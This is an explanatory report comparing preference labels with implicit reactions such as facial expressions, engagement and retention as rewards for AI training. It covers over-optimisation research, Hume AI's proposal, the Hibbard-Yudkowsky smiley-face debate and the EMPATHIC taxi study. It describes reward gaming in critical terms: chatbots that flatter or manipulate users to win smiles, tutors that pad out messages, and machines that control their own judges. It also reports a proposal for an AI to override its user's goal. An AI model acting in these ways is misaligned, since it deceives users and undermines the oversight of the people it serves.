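# Training AI on human reactions: facial expression, engagement and later satisfaction as reward, compared with preference labels

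## Two ways to learn from people: asking them and watching them

The developers of an AI system need some measure of what people want from it. Usually they ask, by hiring people to compare two answers from a chatbot and mark the better one. They can also watch how people react in ordinary use, such as whether someone frowns on a video call, whether a user sends another message or closes the window, and whether a subscriber comes back the next week or cancels. Engineers can turn any of these reactions into a reward, the number that training is meant to increase. Reactions come free with use, so developers can collect them on a larger scale than judgements they have to pay for. But a system trained to produce signs of happiness may get better at producing those signs without making people any happier.

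### Reinforcement learning

Both approaches feed into reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the system observes a situation (the state), takes an action and receives a reward, a single number for how well it did. The rule that leads from states to actions is the policy. Training adjusts the policy so that the rewards add up to as much as possible, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) writes that total, for a run of H steps, as

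$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(s_h,a_h)$$

Here, s and a are the state and the action at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply.

In a video game the reward is the score, but nobody has a formula for a kind or useful reply. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) notes that for many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem. Having a person score every action is impractical because it takes far too many scores, training has to stop and wait for each one, and people do not use numbers consistently.

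### RLHF and the Bradley-Terry formula

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot using a model that predicts human feedback. The chatbot first writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. This deliberate judgement is a preference label. Engineers use many such labels to train the predictive model, called the reward model, which gives each answer a score. The chatbot then writes new answers, and the reward model scores them without the rater. Reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot towards answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Raters compare answers instead of writing their own because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, judging is much easier than writing.

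A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the labels to the scores. If the reward model gives answer A the score r_A and answer B the score r_B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 1, and the chance that the rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent. Only the difference matters, so scores of 5.2 and 4.2 also give 73 per cent. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives about 95 per cent.

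During training, engineers have the labels but not the scores, so they adjust the reward model until its scores make those labels as probable as possible. If the rater in the example picks A, the adjustment pushes the two scores a little further apart. If the rater picks B, which the formula put at 27 per cent, the adjustment moves the scores closer together and is nearly three times as large.

Preference labels also have problems. Lambert notes that the theorem which justifies summing up a person's wants in one number assumes consistent preferences, but raters' preferences drift during labelling and depend on the question's framing. According to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook, collecting labels well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. A smaller contract costs about half a million, the vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks, and the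 buyer can expect to throw away much of the early material. Labels also work best on answers from the current family of models, so each new family needs new labels.

### Implicit feedback

Implicit feedback is information about quality that comes from behaviour not meant to teach the system, such as a frown or a return visit. Builders of search engines and recommender systems (software that picks films, news or goods for a user) used it long before chatbots. It differs from preference labels in five ways.

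| | Preference label | Implicit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives it | Usually a hired rater who follows written guidelines | Anyone who uses the system |
| Is it meant to teach? | Yes | No; the person is reading, shopping or talking |
| When it arrives | When a rater gets to the pair, on the vendor's schedule | From under a second to weeks after the answer |
| What it costs | Wages, instructions, quality control | No extra effort from the user; the company pays for recording and interpretation |
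| What silence means | Little, since the rater's job is to answer | Dislike, indifference, ignorance or a ringing doorbell |

The first row is a real advantage for reactions. Hired raters may not share the priorities of everyday users. Voluntary ratings have a different bias. Jannach, Lerche and Zanker (2018) observe in *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback* that in many settings only a few heavy users give enough ratings, while behaviour data comes from all users.

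Kelly and Teevan, in *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, report that implicit measures are generally thought to be less accurate than asking people, and describe trials that compared the two. In one, by Morita and Shinoda, eight people read some 8,000 newsgroup articles over six weeks and rated their interest in each. The best rule the experimenters found counted an article as interesting if the reader spent more than twenty seconds on it. This rule identified 30 per cent of the interesting articles, and 70 per cent of the articles it selected were interesting. In another trial, Claypool and colleagues had 75 students browse the web and rate the pages. Time on the page and total scrolling predicted high ratings, but the number of mouse clicks did not. The experimenters could tell which behaviours were informative only because they had also asked people for ratings.

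Silence is the hardest of the five. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a recommender for television from viewing records alone. A viewer who never watched a show may dislike it, or may never have heard of it. Presence is doubtful as well, since the set may be on while the viewer sleeps. Their answer was to split each record into a guess and a degree of confidence in the guess. If r is the number of times a person watched a show, the guess is "likes it" whenever r is above zero and "does not" otherwise, and the confidence is

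$$c = 1 + \alpha r$$

with α set to 40. A show watched twice gets a weight of 81 and an unwatched show a weight of 1, so silence counts as a very faint no. Nor does a large r mean great love. People may see their favourite film once and watch a fairly good series every week, so the amount of use shows how sure one can be that they like a thing at all. Anyone who rewards a chatbot for time spent is reading the same kind of number as a degree of liking.

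Thumbs-up buttons and hearts don't fit neatly into this scheme. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the heart reactions in Meta's chatbot an implicit signal, although users have to press on a message and choose the heart. Jannach and colleagues count likes and thumbs as explicit feedback. They suggest that the confusion arises because users can often only click yes or give no response, and algorithms built for implicit feedback handle such data well. They add that the two kinds overlap, since someone may give five stars mainly as a private reminder. To avoid confusion, this report uses the term "user rating" for a deliberate click by a user, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. A user rating lies between a preference label and implicit feedback because it is a judgement, like the label, but comes unasked from an ordinary user, like a frown or a return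 visit. Because nobody has to click, Metz and colleagues advise reading a voluntary thumb as a sign of a very good or very bad answer, and they note that silence can be mistaken for agreement.

### From a signal to a reward

A company might want to reward its chatbot when the user sends another message within ten minutes. Using its logs, engineers mark each past reply 1 if another message followed in that time and 0 if none did. They then train a classifier, a model that outputs the probability of a category, to predict the mark from the reply and the conversation before it. If the classifier gives one draft a 62 per cent chance of a further message and another 48 per cent, the rewards are 0.62 and 0.48, and training favours the first draft. Han and colleagues made their reward from hearts in this way. The classifier is a reward model like the one in RLHF, but it is trained on what users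 did instead of on preference labels.

Logs are weaker evidence than ratings in one respect. A rater compares two answers to the same prompt, so the topic can't explain the preference. The log holds only one answer per prompt, and people talking about a break-up will probably write more messages than people checking a train time, whatever the chatbot says. The classifier therefore has to separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the reply. It also has to learn from examples labelled zero that include people who stopped writing for unrelated reasons, such as their train arriving.

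When the feedback comes from faces, someone must first decide what reward to assign to the movements of the brow and mouth that a camera records. Metz and colleagues formally distinguish a slider, whose value can serve directly as feedback, from an implicit signal, which needs a statistical model to turn the measurement into a reward. A reaction mapping is a learned function from recorded reactions to reward values, so it works only while a person is in front of the camera. A classifier that predicts the reaction from the text can score millions of replies that no one has read. Much of the promise of scale depends on replacing recorded reactions with predicted ones, and so does much of the risk, because there is no real reaction to show when a prediction is wrong.

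### Proxies and over-optimisation

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what is wanted. Suppose the makers of a homework helper want pupils to learn, but reward it for each further message a pupil sends. At first, clearer and friendlier explanations keep pupils at the task, so messages and learning rise together. With more training, the helper splits each explanation into five pieces and ends every piece with a teasing question. Messages keep rising, but pupils learn less per evening than they did in the first week. This is called over-optimisation, which means pushing a proxy so hard that it keeps rising while the thing it stands for stalls or falls.

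Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let one large reward model play the part of the human and define the true score. Smaller reward models learned from its labels and served as proxies. One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one. The true score followed

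$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model, and α and β are constants that they fitted to the data. The true score climbs until d reaches α/2β and then falls, and at α/β the whole gain is gone. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a different shape, also with a rise and then a decline.

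More data helps, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked with up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the engineers allow. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. With K large enough, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and so multiplies the gain by about 1.4. If reactions follow a similar law, which the experiments did not test, having a thousand times as many of them is worth much less than it sounds.

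Another reason for caution about volume is that in both experiments the labels came from the same model that defined the true score, so every extra label brought the proxy closer to the truth. Extra reactions may not do this. A million more logged conversations would make the homework helper's classifier better at predicting further messages, but would not make those messages a better measure of learning. Preference labels have a similar gap, between what a rater marks and what is good for the user. Only trials with people can show how large the gap is for each kind of feedback.

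### How long the signal takes

A user's face can change in under a second. The next message takes seconds or minutes, and a decision to keep or delete what an assistant wrote may take longer. A return visit comes days or weeks later. It is useful to order existing systems by this delay because two things change as it grows, with opposing effects.

One problem is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action deserves the credit or blame for a later outcome. If a listener winces halfway through a sentence, there are few possible causes. If a user comes back after ten days, the cause may be any of forty replies, or a free evening, or a friend's recommendation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that, for feedback in general, judging a whole episode gives the person more context, but a judgement on a single step is much easier to learn from. Han and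 colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention, the share of users still active after a set number of days, can be much harder to model than a heart reaction.

The other is how much the person knows by the time they react. Someone can smile sincerely at a flattering answer at noon, act on it in the afternoon and regret it by the evening. Even a camera that recorded the smile correctly would miss the regret. A signal from the following week, such as whether the person comes back, could reflect it, although people also return to things out of habit.

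## Two proposals to reward machines for human happiness: Bill Hibbard in 2001 and Hume AI in 2023

In December 2023 Alan Cowen, an emotion scientist who ran the start-up Hume AI, described a way to train a language model on people's quick and slow reactions. He was speaking to Nathan Labenz on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Hume CEO Alan Cowen on Creating Emotionally Aware AI*. People would talk with the model on camera, and software would measure their faces and voices to provide the reward. Cowen wanted to do this over minutes and hours, and over days for people who kept using the product. He claimed that this method would scale, whereas RLHF does not, and that training AI to improve people's well-being over time is "basically the solution to the alignment problem", the problem of making AI systems act in people's interests.

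The idea predates Hume and goes back to 2001, when Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed building machines that recognise human happiness and reward other machines for causing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that a machine rewarded this way might fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Much of their argument also applies to Cowen's plan.

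### How a sigh becomes a reward

Hume's measurements start with surveys. Cowen said the company had recruited hundreds of thousands of people, who talked to each other or to an AI, watched videos and acted out expressions. They then reported what they had felt and what they thought the other person had felt. Hume assigned the tasks at random because certain people appear more often in certain settings in everyday video. A model trained on such video can confuse a person's identity with their expression.

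Participants answered by picking from a list of more than fifty emotion words. Cowen's team had also tried sliders for qualities such as pleasantness and calm. The researchers could predict nearly all the explainable variation in the slider positions from the words people chose, but only 20 per cent of the variation in the words from the slider positions.

Engineers use the survey answers to train models that score faces, tone of speech, and sounds such as laughs and sighs. Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ* defines a score as the likelihood that an average observer would use a given emotion word for the expression. A high score for amusement means that the person looks or sounds amused. The company warns that the scores are "not a direct readout" of experience.

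Hume's engineers next brought these scores into a language model, which reads and writes text as tokens (words or parts of words). They created extra tokens for expressions and placed them among the words of recorded conversations, with further tokens to mark who was speaking. They then trained an existing language model further on tens of billions of these mixed tokens. Besides learning to predict the next word, as language models ordinarily do, it learned to predict the next expression, and so which words tend to bring on which expressions. If a support agent offers a refund in three weeks and the customer sighs and says "fine", a model that had only the transcript would have no record of the sigh and would interpret "fine" as satisfaction.

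The engineers also need to know whether a conversation went well. A company that uses Hume's service uploads recordings with a label for each, and Hume trains a predictor that estimates the label from the words and the expressions together. Cowen said that one or two hundred support calls are enough if a manager listens to them and judges each one. Customers' own satisfaction ratings are noisier, in his view, because a caller may be angry about something the company can't control. The predictor can then score millions of calls that nobody has judged. If its output becomes the reward, then

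$$r=\hat P(\text{good outcome}\mid \text{words},\ \text{expressions})$$

where the hat marks an estimate.

The expressions in this formula can come from a person on camera. The language model could also predict them for a reply no one has heard, since it has learned which words tend to prompt reactions such as a sigh.

Cowen's plan relies on deliberate human judgement both in the surveys used to train the models to recognise a frown and in the manager's verdict on the calls. RLHF also uses a model to extend a limited number of human judgements to new cases, so the two methods differ less than Cowen suggested. Cowen's plan adds a further source of evidence, because each new conversation on camera records the reactions of the person the system is meant to serve.

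### What "it scales" could mean

Labenz had brought up the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' term for the finding that general methods fed with more data and computing power usually beat methods that rely on human handiwork. Cowen predicted, without giving measurements, that people would also learn a bitter lesson about RLHF, which is that it does not scale. His claim combines three others, and each can be true even if the next is false.

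Cowen's claim that reactions give more data per dollar is the easiest to check. Hume charged 2.76 cents a minute to process video with sound, or $1.66 an hour. In a ten-minute conversation with twenty replies from the AI, that comes to about 1.4 cents a reply. Labenz compared the price with a call-centre wage of $20 an hour. At that wage, 1.4 cents buys two and a half seconds of a person's time, which is too short to read two answers, let alone compare them. Cowen is probably right about price, as long as enough users agree to be filmed. But each measurement may give engineers less information than a preference label, because most people's expressions change little from one reply to the next, while a label always records a choice.

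Cowen's proposal also depends on the reward model continuing to improve as the data grow. To test this, engineers could train it on ten thousand filmed conversations, then a hundred thousand, then a million, and each time compare its scores with a separate measure, such as whether the same people later said the conversation had helped. Chai Research ran tests of this general kind on behaviour in text chats. Cowen's evidence was that expressions and words together predict depression, or the outcome of a support call, better than words alone, though he gave no figures for how much better. This is a reason to record more about each conversation, but it doesn't show what happens as the number of conversations increases.

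The hardest claim to establish is that the trained system keeps getting better for people as it earns more reward. A rising smile score wouldn't establish this, because the score would also rise under the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. To test the claim, researchers would have to train several versions of a chatbot on the reaction reward for different lengths of time, give each version to a different group, and ask people some weeks later how they were doing. If the versions trained longest left people worse off, cheap data and an accurate smile predictor would only make it easier to train a harmful system.

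### What Hume published and what became of the company

Hume's best-documented use of reinforcement learning is in EVI 3, a voice model from 2025. In *Introducing EVI 3*, Cowen wrote that the company had used it to teach the model the "preferred qualities" of any human voice. Hume asked people to talk for one to three minutes with EVI 3 and with OpenAI's GPT-4o, without telling them which was which. Their only instruction was to get the AI to say something interesting. They rated the conversations on seven qualities, including amusement, empathy and response speed, and EVI 3 scored higher on all seven. This is decent evidence that people liked the voice, but it does little to test Cowen's larger plan. The participants gave deliberate ratings straight after a short chat, and Cowen did not report how quality changed with the amount of reaction data or how anyone felt a week later.

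Hume AI's *Announcing EVI 3 API* gives figures of trillions of tokens of text and millions of hours of speech. Hume used this data for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict language and sound before any training with rewards. The figures are evidence that Hume could train on a great deal of speech, but not that a reward improves with more reactions. Closer to the 2023 idea, the company's FAQ suggests that the maker of an AI tutor could find which expressions predict pupils' performance and well-being, and fine-tune the tutor on those. This approach is sensible because it checks the expressions against an outcome before rewarding them, but Hume offers it as a suggestion to customers and reports no results.

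In January 2026 Cowen left for Google. Hume also licensed some of its technology to Google on a non-exclusive basis, according to Content Engine's *Hume AI Appoints New CEO*, a copy of the company's press release. His successor, Andrew Ettinger, had been chief revenue officer at Appen, according to HIT Consultant's *Hume AI Taps Appen Veteran Andrew Ettinger as CEO* (2026). Appen supplies data labelled by people, and Hume has since moved in the same direction. In *The science behind emotionally intelligent voice AI*, Hume offers data, measurements and feedback to developers of voice models. Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, a post about Hume's benchmark for voice AI, lists "human preference data" among the services on offer.

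Hume now sells the material for RLHF, which its founder said does not scale. This change is weak evidence about whether reactions would have worked as a reward, because a start-up can change its product for many reasons. Hume still measures faces. It closed the old version of its measurement service in June 2026, but Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API* describes a new one that scores faces as well as voices. The suggested uses are labelling recordings, checking artificial speech and monitoring live calls.

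### Well-being as the goal

Cowen's second claim depends on a distinction between happiness and well-being. He uses "happiness" to mean positive emotion in the moment, while well-being also includes how satisfied people are when they look back on their lives. He had set out his aim in 2022 in *Can AI Teach Itself to Improve Our Well-Being?*, where he complained that the algorithms people deal with all day are often designed to increase things like time spent in an app, and may treat a user's anger as a good sign because angry people stay. He wanted algorithms that treat anger as a sign that something has gone wrong.

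In the interview, Cowen applied this to AI that acts on someone's behalf. If a user tells an AI to maximize a bank balance by next week, an AI that can predict only the balance may choose a method the user would hate. Cowen wants the AI to predict how each method affects people's well-being as accurately as it predicts the balance, and to give well-being more weight than any other goal, including the one the user set. Because of that priority, it would also refuse a harmful request and explain who would be hurt.

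He admitted that developers can test only so much before release, because finding out whether an AI improves someone's life means following that person for years. He proposed learning as much as possible from existing recordings of people interacting, and letting the AI continue to learn once people use it. He believed that the necessary long-term data on people's reactions and emotional states exist, just as data on bank balances do. That is doubtful, because nobody records how people's lives are going as thoroughly as banks record balances.

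The Hume Initiative, Hume's non-profit sister organisation, was more careful about relying on expressions. Its *Guiding Principles* measure well-being by people's reports of their emotions and life satisfaction, and list emotional expression as one of several "proxies", alongside health and the achievement of goals. They also warn that an AI which observes people's emotions while working towards sales or engagement can learn to manipulate them. To prevent this, the *Guiding Principles* recommend that developers have the AI treat emotional behaviour as an end in itself.

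That remedy is risky on its own, because an AI that treats laughter as an end will produce it by any means available. The Initiative adds that developers should use measures of well-being to decide whether to increase or reduce such behaviour. This makes the principle safer, but it requires a measure of well-being that is not based on facial expressions. The Initiative also considers the people affected the best judges of whether a technology serves their well-being. That is hard to reconcile with an AI that overrules its user in the name of the user's well-being, unless the user can overrule it in turn.

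### Hibbard's machine that loves everyone

Hibbard (2001), in the magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed giving machines one built-in value, love for all humans, meaning that human happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had just done. He argued that animals also learn from built-in values, such as attraction to food and avoidance of pain. He saw problems with relying on rules, such as the laws against harming people that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey, because laws are ambiguous and he worried that a machine with the mind of a brilliant lawyer would look for loopholes.

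Hibbard proposed that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their source of reward. In the terms used for chatbots today, engineers would train the mapping from human reactions to reward once and then freeze it.

Hibbard saw that a machine that maximises average happiness might raise the average by letting unhappy people die, so he wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children. He also thought that engineers could train machines to predict future happiness, health and wealth, and reward them for the predictions. His 2001 proposal therefore already contained the long time horizon of Cowen's, though only in outline.

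### The smiley-face objection

Yudkowsky raised the smiley-face objection in a 2006 draft of a book chapter and worked out the argument two years later in *Magical Categories*. The argument there has four premises, the last mostly implicit.

1. The machine learns what happiness looks like from examples that people have labelled.
2. The examples leave the concept open. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power 65,536 possible pictures, and vastly more ways to sort them into smiles and everything else. Huge numbers of these sortings agree on every example in the training set. Which one the machine adopts depends on its way of generalising.
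3. A machine with great powers will meet, and can make, things that were not among the examples, such as a smiley face the size of a molecule. People can see at once that this should not count, but they are drawing on what they want from the machine, and nothing in the labelled pictures recorded that.
4. The machine does whatever earns the most reward. If molecular faces count as smiles, they are by far the cheapest smiles to make.

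The machine may therefore turn any matter it can reach into tiny faces. To show how a learned concept can go wrong unnoticed, Yudkowsky told a story that he said might not be true. In it, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network passed every test on the researchers' photographs but failed on the Pentagon's, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

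The counting argument is weaker than it looks, because it also implies that no program could learn to recognise a cat in a new photograph, which programs can do. Yudkowsky himself attributes this to programs favouring some ways of sorting over others. The objection therefore depends mainly on unfamiliar cases and on the machine's search for easy ways to earn reward. A concept that works well on ordinary photographs may still fail on an object that a machine designed to score highly.

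He also argued that smiles would be the wrong goal even if the machine identified them exactly as Hibbard would. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so the design seems to work. Once it is strong enough, it can fix people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them.

### Hibbard's reply and his new design

In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several discussion lists, Hibbard (2006) made three complaints about the draft chapter. He said he had never proposed using a neural network like the army's. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that it would not mistake a molecular picture for a happy person. He also said he had replaced the 2001 design two years earlier, so critics should address the new one.

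The complaint about accuracy is a fair answer to the molecular faces if the recogniser follows human judgement in cases that no one has labelled, which Yudkowsky doubted. Any machine can tell a molecular face from a human one, just as it can tell any two photographs apart, but neither that ability nor intelligence alone ensures that it rewards only the faces people want it to. Accuracy also doesn't help with the permanent smiles, which would be real smiles on real faces.

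Hibbard's new design, in a 2004 paper, replaced the frozen recogniser with one that kept learning. He expected the world to change, especially once intelligent machines were at work in it, and thought recognition should change too. One set of learning processes would learn who is human and who is happy, and would be rewarded when people agreed with its judgments. Another set would learn how to behave, and would be rewarded when the people recognised by the first set were happy.

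This is an improvement, because when something new turns up, people can say whether it counts and the recogniser can learn from their answer. The design also combines the two kinds of feedback, since agreeing with a verdict is a deliberate judgement, much like a preference label, and it corrects the reading of faces. But only those the recogniser already counts as human can agree or disagree, so their answers could confirm an error about who is human. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would now mass-produce things that resemble programmers saying yes. Much of his criticism applies only if the machine can control or replace the people who judge it.

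### How much of the objection applies to Cowen's plan

A chatbot has no molecular factories, and its owners can retrain it or switch it off, so it could not fill the galaxy with smiley faces. Most of the argument still applies, though. Hume's models also learn from labelled examples, and the labels record how an expression looks to an observer. The reward can differ from a person's well-being in three ways: the label may not match the expression, the expression may not match the feeling, and the feeling may not reflect how the person's life is going.

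Unfamiliar cases can also arise without exotic technology. Hume trained its models on recordings of people talking to each other and to existing AI systems. After months of training to raise the reward, a chatbot may talk in a way that nobody in those recordings did, so the predictor's accuracy on the recordings doesn't guarantee that it will be accurate on the chatbot's conversations. Under both plans, training favors whatever raises the reward most easily. A chatbot can't wire anyone's mouth into a smile, but it can get sincere smiles by flattering, joking and avoiding bad news. Better cameras would not prevent this, because the smiles are real and the cameras already record them correctly.

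Cowen's longer time horizon is meant to address this problem, since a score taken later in the week could reflect harm from flattery that made the user smile at first. TWiT's *The Ethics of AI That Reads Your Emotions*, a summary of a later interview, reports his warning that systems trained for positive signals in the moment can become sycophantic, flattering users without helping them. He preferred to measure whether people became happier, healthier and more socially connected. If the later measurements capture those things, they would resolve much of the objection to rewarding smiles. If they are only more facial readings, a chatbot can still score well by becoming a pleasant habit, and people who have stopped using it are not measured.

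Measuring happiness over a long horizon also removes much of Cowen's price advantage. Suppose someone talks with a chatbot for ten minutes a day over thirty days and gets twenty replies each day. Processing the video costs $8.28 at Hume's 2023 price. That pays for six hundred measurements if each reply is rewarded according to the person's immediate reaction, but only one if the reward is how the person is doing on the thirtieth day. Engineers must then divide the credit for that one result among six hundred replies. The scaling claim is therefore based on quick reactions, which are cheap and plentiful, while the alignment claim depends on the slower measurements.

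Both men proposed to use prediction to deal with the delay between an action and its reward. Hibbard's *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002) argues that a mind that can simulate events can simulate an action and its distant reward close together, and so learn from rewards that arrive late and unpredictably. Cowen's AI would likewise estimate next year's well-being from today's conversation. Such an estimate can serve immediately as a reward for every reply, but it is another proxy that a policy can learn to exploit. Because the actual outcome is a year away, engineers may not discover the exploitation until the system has been in use for most of that year.

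## EMPATHIC: learning a taxi game from the faces of people watching

Hibbard and Cowen described plans, but Cui, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin and the engineering company Bosch tried a small version of the idea on a computer game. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), they filmed people watching a simulated taxi win or lose money for them. They trained a network to infer the wins and losses from the viewers' faces, then had the taxi learn from the faces of new viewers. The game's score let the team check each inference against the right answer, which is much harder with a chatbot conversation.

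### A taxi that plays with the viewer's money

The game, Robotaxi, takes place on an eight-by-eight grid. At each step the taxi goes straight, turns left or turns right. Its score changes only when it picks up a passenger (+6), hits a roadblock (−1) or hits a parked car (−5).

The taxi did not learn during filming. It chose one of the three kinds of object at random, drove towards it, and chose again after every hit, so it often headed straight for a parked car. It also had a one in ten chance of choosing again at each step. The experimenters hoped these sudden changes of target would surprise viewers and so produce more reactions.

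Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched three rounds each. They started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 per round to lease a taxi, and gained or lost a dollar for every point. At the end they exchanged their chips for a gift card. Training a reaction mapping requires recorded faces labeled with the correct reward, but engineers can't directly observe what a viewer wants. The payments gave viewers a reason to want a high score, so the team could label the face that went with each event with that event's points: +6, −1 or −5.

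The experimenters told viewers that their reactions were being recorded "for research purposes" and did not mention teaching. Viewers who knew they were teaching might have made facial expressions deliberately, and their feedback would then no longer have been implicit.

### From video to a guess about the reward

The team first checked whether people could do the job. Six of the experimenters watched the recordings next to a version of the game in which coloured blocks hid what each object was, and tried to rank the three kinds of object from best to worst. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that compares every pair of objects:

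$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the right order}-\text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, a fully reversed one scores −1, and guessing averages 0. The six judges averaged 0.21, so they put about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order. Guessing would give a result at least this far from zero about 8 per cent of the time (p = 0.078), so this could be luck. One judge reached 0.57, which is very unlikely to be luck, and another scored below zero. The faces evidently held some information, but most of the judges had trouble using it.

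Two of the experimenters also marked smiles, frowns, nods and four other gestures in the videos without seeing the game. Frowns tended to go with losses and nods with gains. Smiles were common but didn't reliably go with either, although several earlier systems had counted every smile as praise. Viewers' reactions to losing one dollar looked much like their reactions to losing five. Most reactions began between 2.8 seconds before an event, when viewers could see a crash coming, and 3.6 seconds after it.

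The reaction mapping turns video into a guess about the reward in four steps.

1. A program called OpenFace estimates the position and angle of the head in each video frame, along with the strength of "action units", small movements such as lowering the brow or pulling up the corners of the mouth.
2. The software subtracts the head's recent average position, because people sit differently, and measures how quickly the head moves back and forth. This helps it pick up nods and shakes.
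3. It merges neighbouring frames and keeps the highest value of each measurement, so that a brief twitch still counts.
4. A neural network takes thirteen merged frames, one from the moment of the event and the twelve that follow, and outputs a probability for each of the three rewards.

The team also tried windows that began before the event, but this one worked best. Because the window runs past the event, the guess always arrives slightly late. The team also trained the network to predict the gestures that the experimenters had marked, and added an extra penalty for mistaking a gain for a loss. The network received no information about the taxi or the map, so the team could try the same mapping on a different task.

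### How one smile and one frown change the taxi's mind

A single guess from a face is unreliable, so the taxi combines many of them. It knows that the three kinds of object are worth +6, −1 and −5, but not which is which. There are six possible orderings, and the taxi starts with an equal belief in each. After an event it updates its belief in each ordering m by the rule

$$P(m\mid q,x)\propto P(q\mid x,m)\,P(m)$$

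where x is the viewer's reaction and q is the reward that the ordering assigns to the object the taxi has just hit. The taxi multiplies its old belief in the ordering by the network's probability for that reward, then rescales the six results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger and the viewer smiles and nods. The network gives probabilities of 0.5 for +6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.2 for −5. The taxi then hits a parked car, the viewer frowns, and the probabilities change to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. These numbers are invented, but the team used the same calculation.

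| Worth +6 | Worth −1 | Worth −5 | Belief at the start | After the smile | After the frown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Roadblock | Car | 17% | 25% | 34% |
| Passenger | Car | Roadblock | 17% | 25% | 27% |
| Roadblock | Passenger | Car | 17% | 15% | 21% |
| Car | Passenger | Roadblock | 17% | 15% | 4% |
| Roadblock | Car | Passenger | 17% | 10% | 11% |
| Car | Roadblock | Passenger | 17% | 10% | 3% |

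For the first row, the smile and the frown each contribute 0.5, and their product is 0.25. The products for all six rows add up to 0.73, so the first row's probability is 0.25 divided by 0.73, or 34 per cent. After two reactions, the probability that passengers are the best thing to hit is just over 60 per cent, and a second identical smile at a passenger would raise it to 75 per cent. It is much less certain which obstacle is worse, because a frown at a small loss looks like a frown at a large one.

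The rule treats every reaction as new evidence, so errors also accumulate. If a viewer always laughs at crashes, the taxi will gradually learn to rate crashes as good.

The taxi then drives as if the most likely ordering were true. It uses faces as evidence of what the viewer wants and is not rewarded for smiles. Hibbard's machine, by contrast, would be rewarded for the happiness it recognised. Cui and colleagues describe a system by Zadok and others that is closer to Hibbard's, since it steers an agent towards behaviour that a model expects to make people smile. Yudkowsky's objection to rewarding smiles mostly doesn't apply to the taxi, but this depends on having a short list of things the viewer might want. Nobody can list everything a chatbot's user might want, and engineers would find it simpler to use the predicted reaction itself as the reward.

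### What seventeen viewers and ten friends can show

For the first test, the team held back one round from each of the seventeen viewers. The mapping ranked the objects in these rounds better than chance (p = 0.0024). A version trained without the marked gestures also beat chance, though less clearly (p = 0.0207). Because the mapping had trained on other rounds with the same people, this test can't show whether it works on new viewers.

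The live test did use people whose reactions the mapping had not been trained on. It took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the experimenters recruited ten friends and ran the sessions at home. The friends were unpaid and had not practiced driving the taxi, which probably weakened their reactions. Even so, the taxi scored better than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions. An appendix gives a slightly more cautious count, with a positive score in nine sessions and a score significantly above random in eight.

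A taxi with an even chance of beating the random policy in each session would win at least nine out of ten sessions about 1 per cent of the time, so this taxi was probably learning something. But with so few sessions, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 55 per cent to nearly 100, and random driving is easy to beat. The taxi's estimated probability that passengers were worth the most came close to 100 per cent in only three of the sessions.

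In the third test, a robot arm sorted rubbish. It earned 2 points for putting a can in the recycling bin and lost 1 for anything else. Fourteen of the original viewers each watched seven of eight short performances. The team simplified the mapping so that it classified reactions only as positive or negative. They then averaged its scores over each performance and over all the viewers, and used the averages to rank the eight performances. The rank correlation with the true scores was 0.70 (p = 0.034).

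This is not directly comparable with the human judges' much lower 0.21, because the judges ranked objects from one face at a time, while the robot's ranking pooled the reactions of many people. Averaging cancels some of the errors in individual faces. A company could use pooled reactions to find out which of two replies people generally like, but they would be less useful for learning what one particular user wants.

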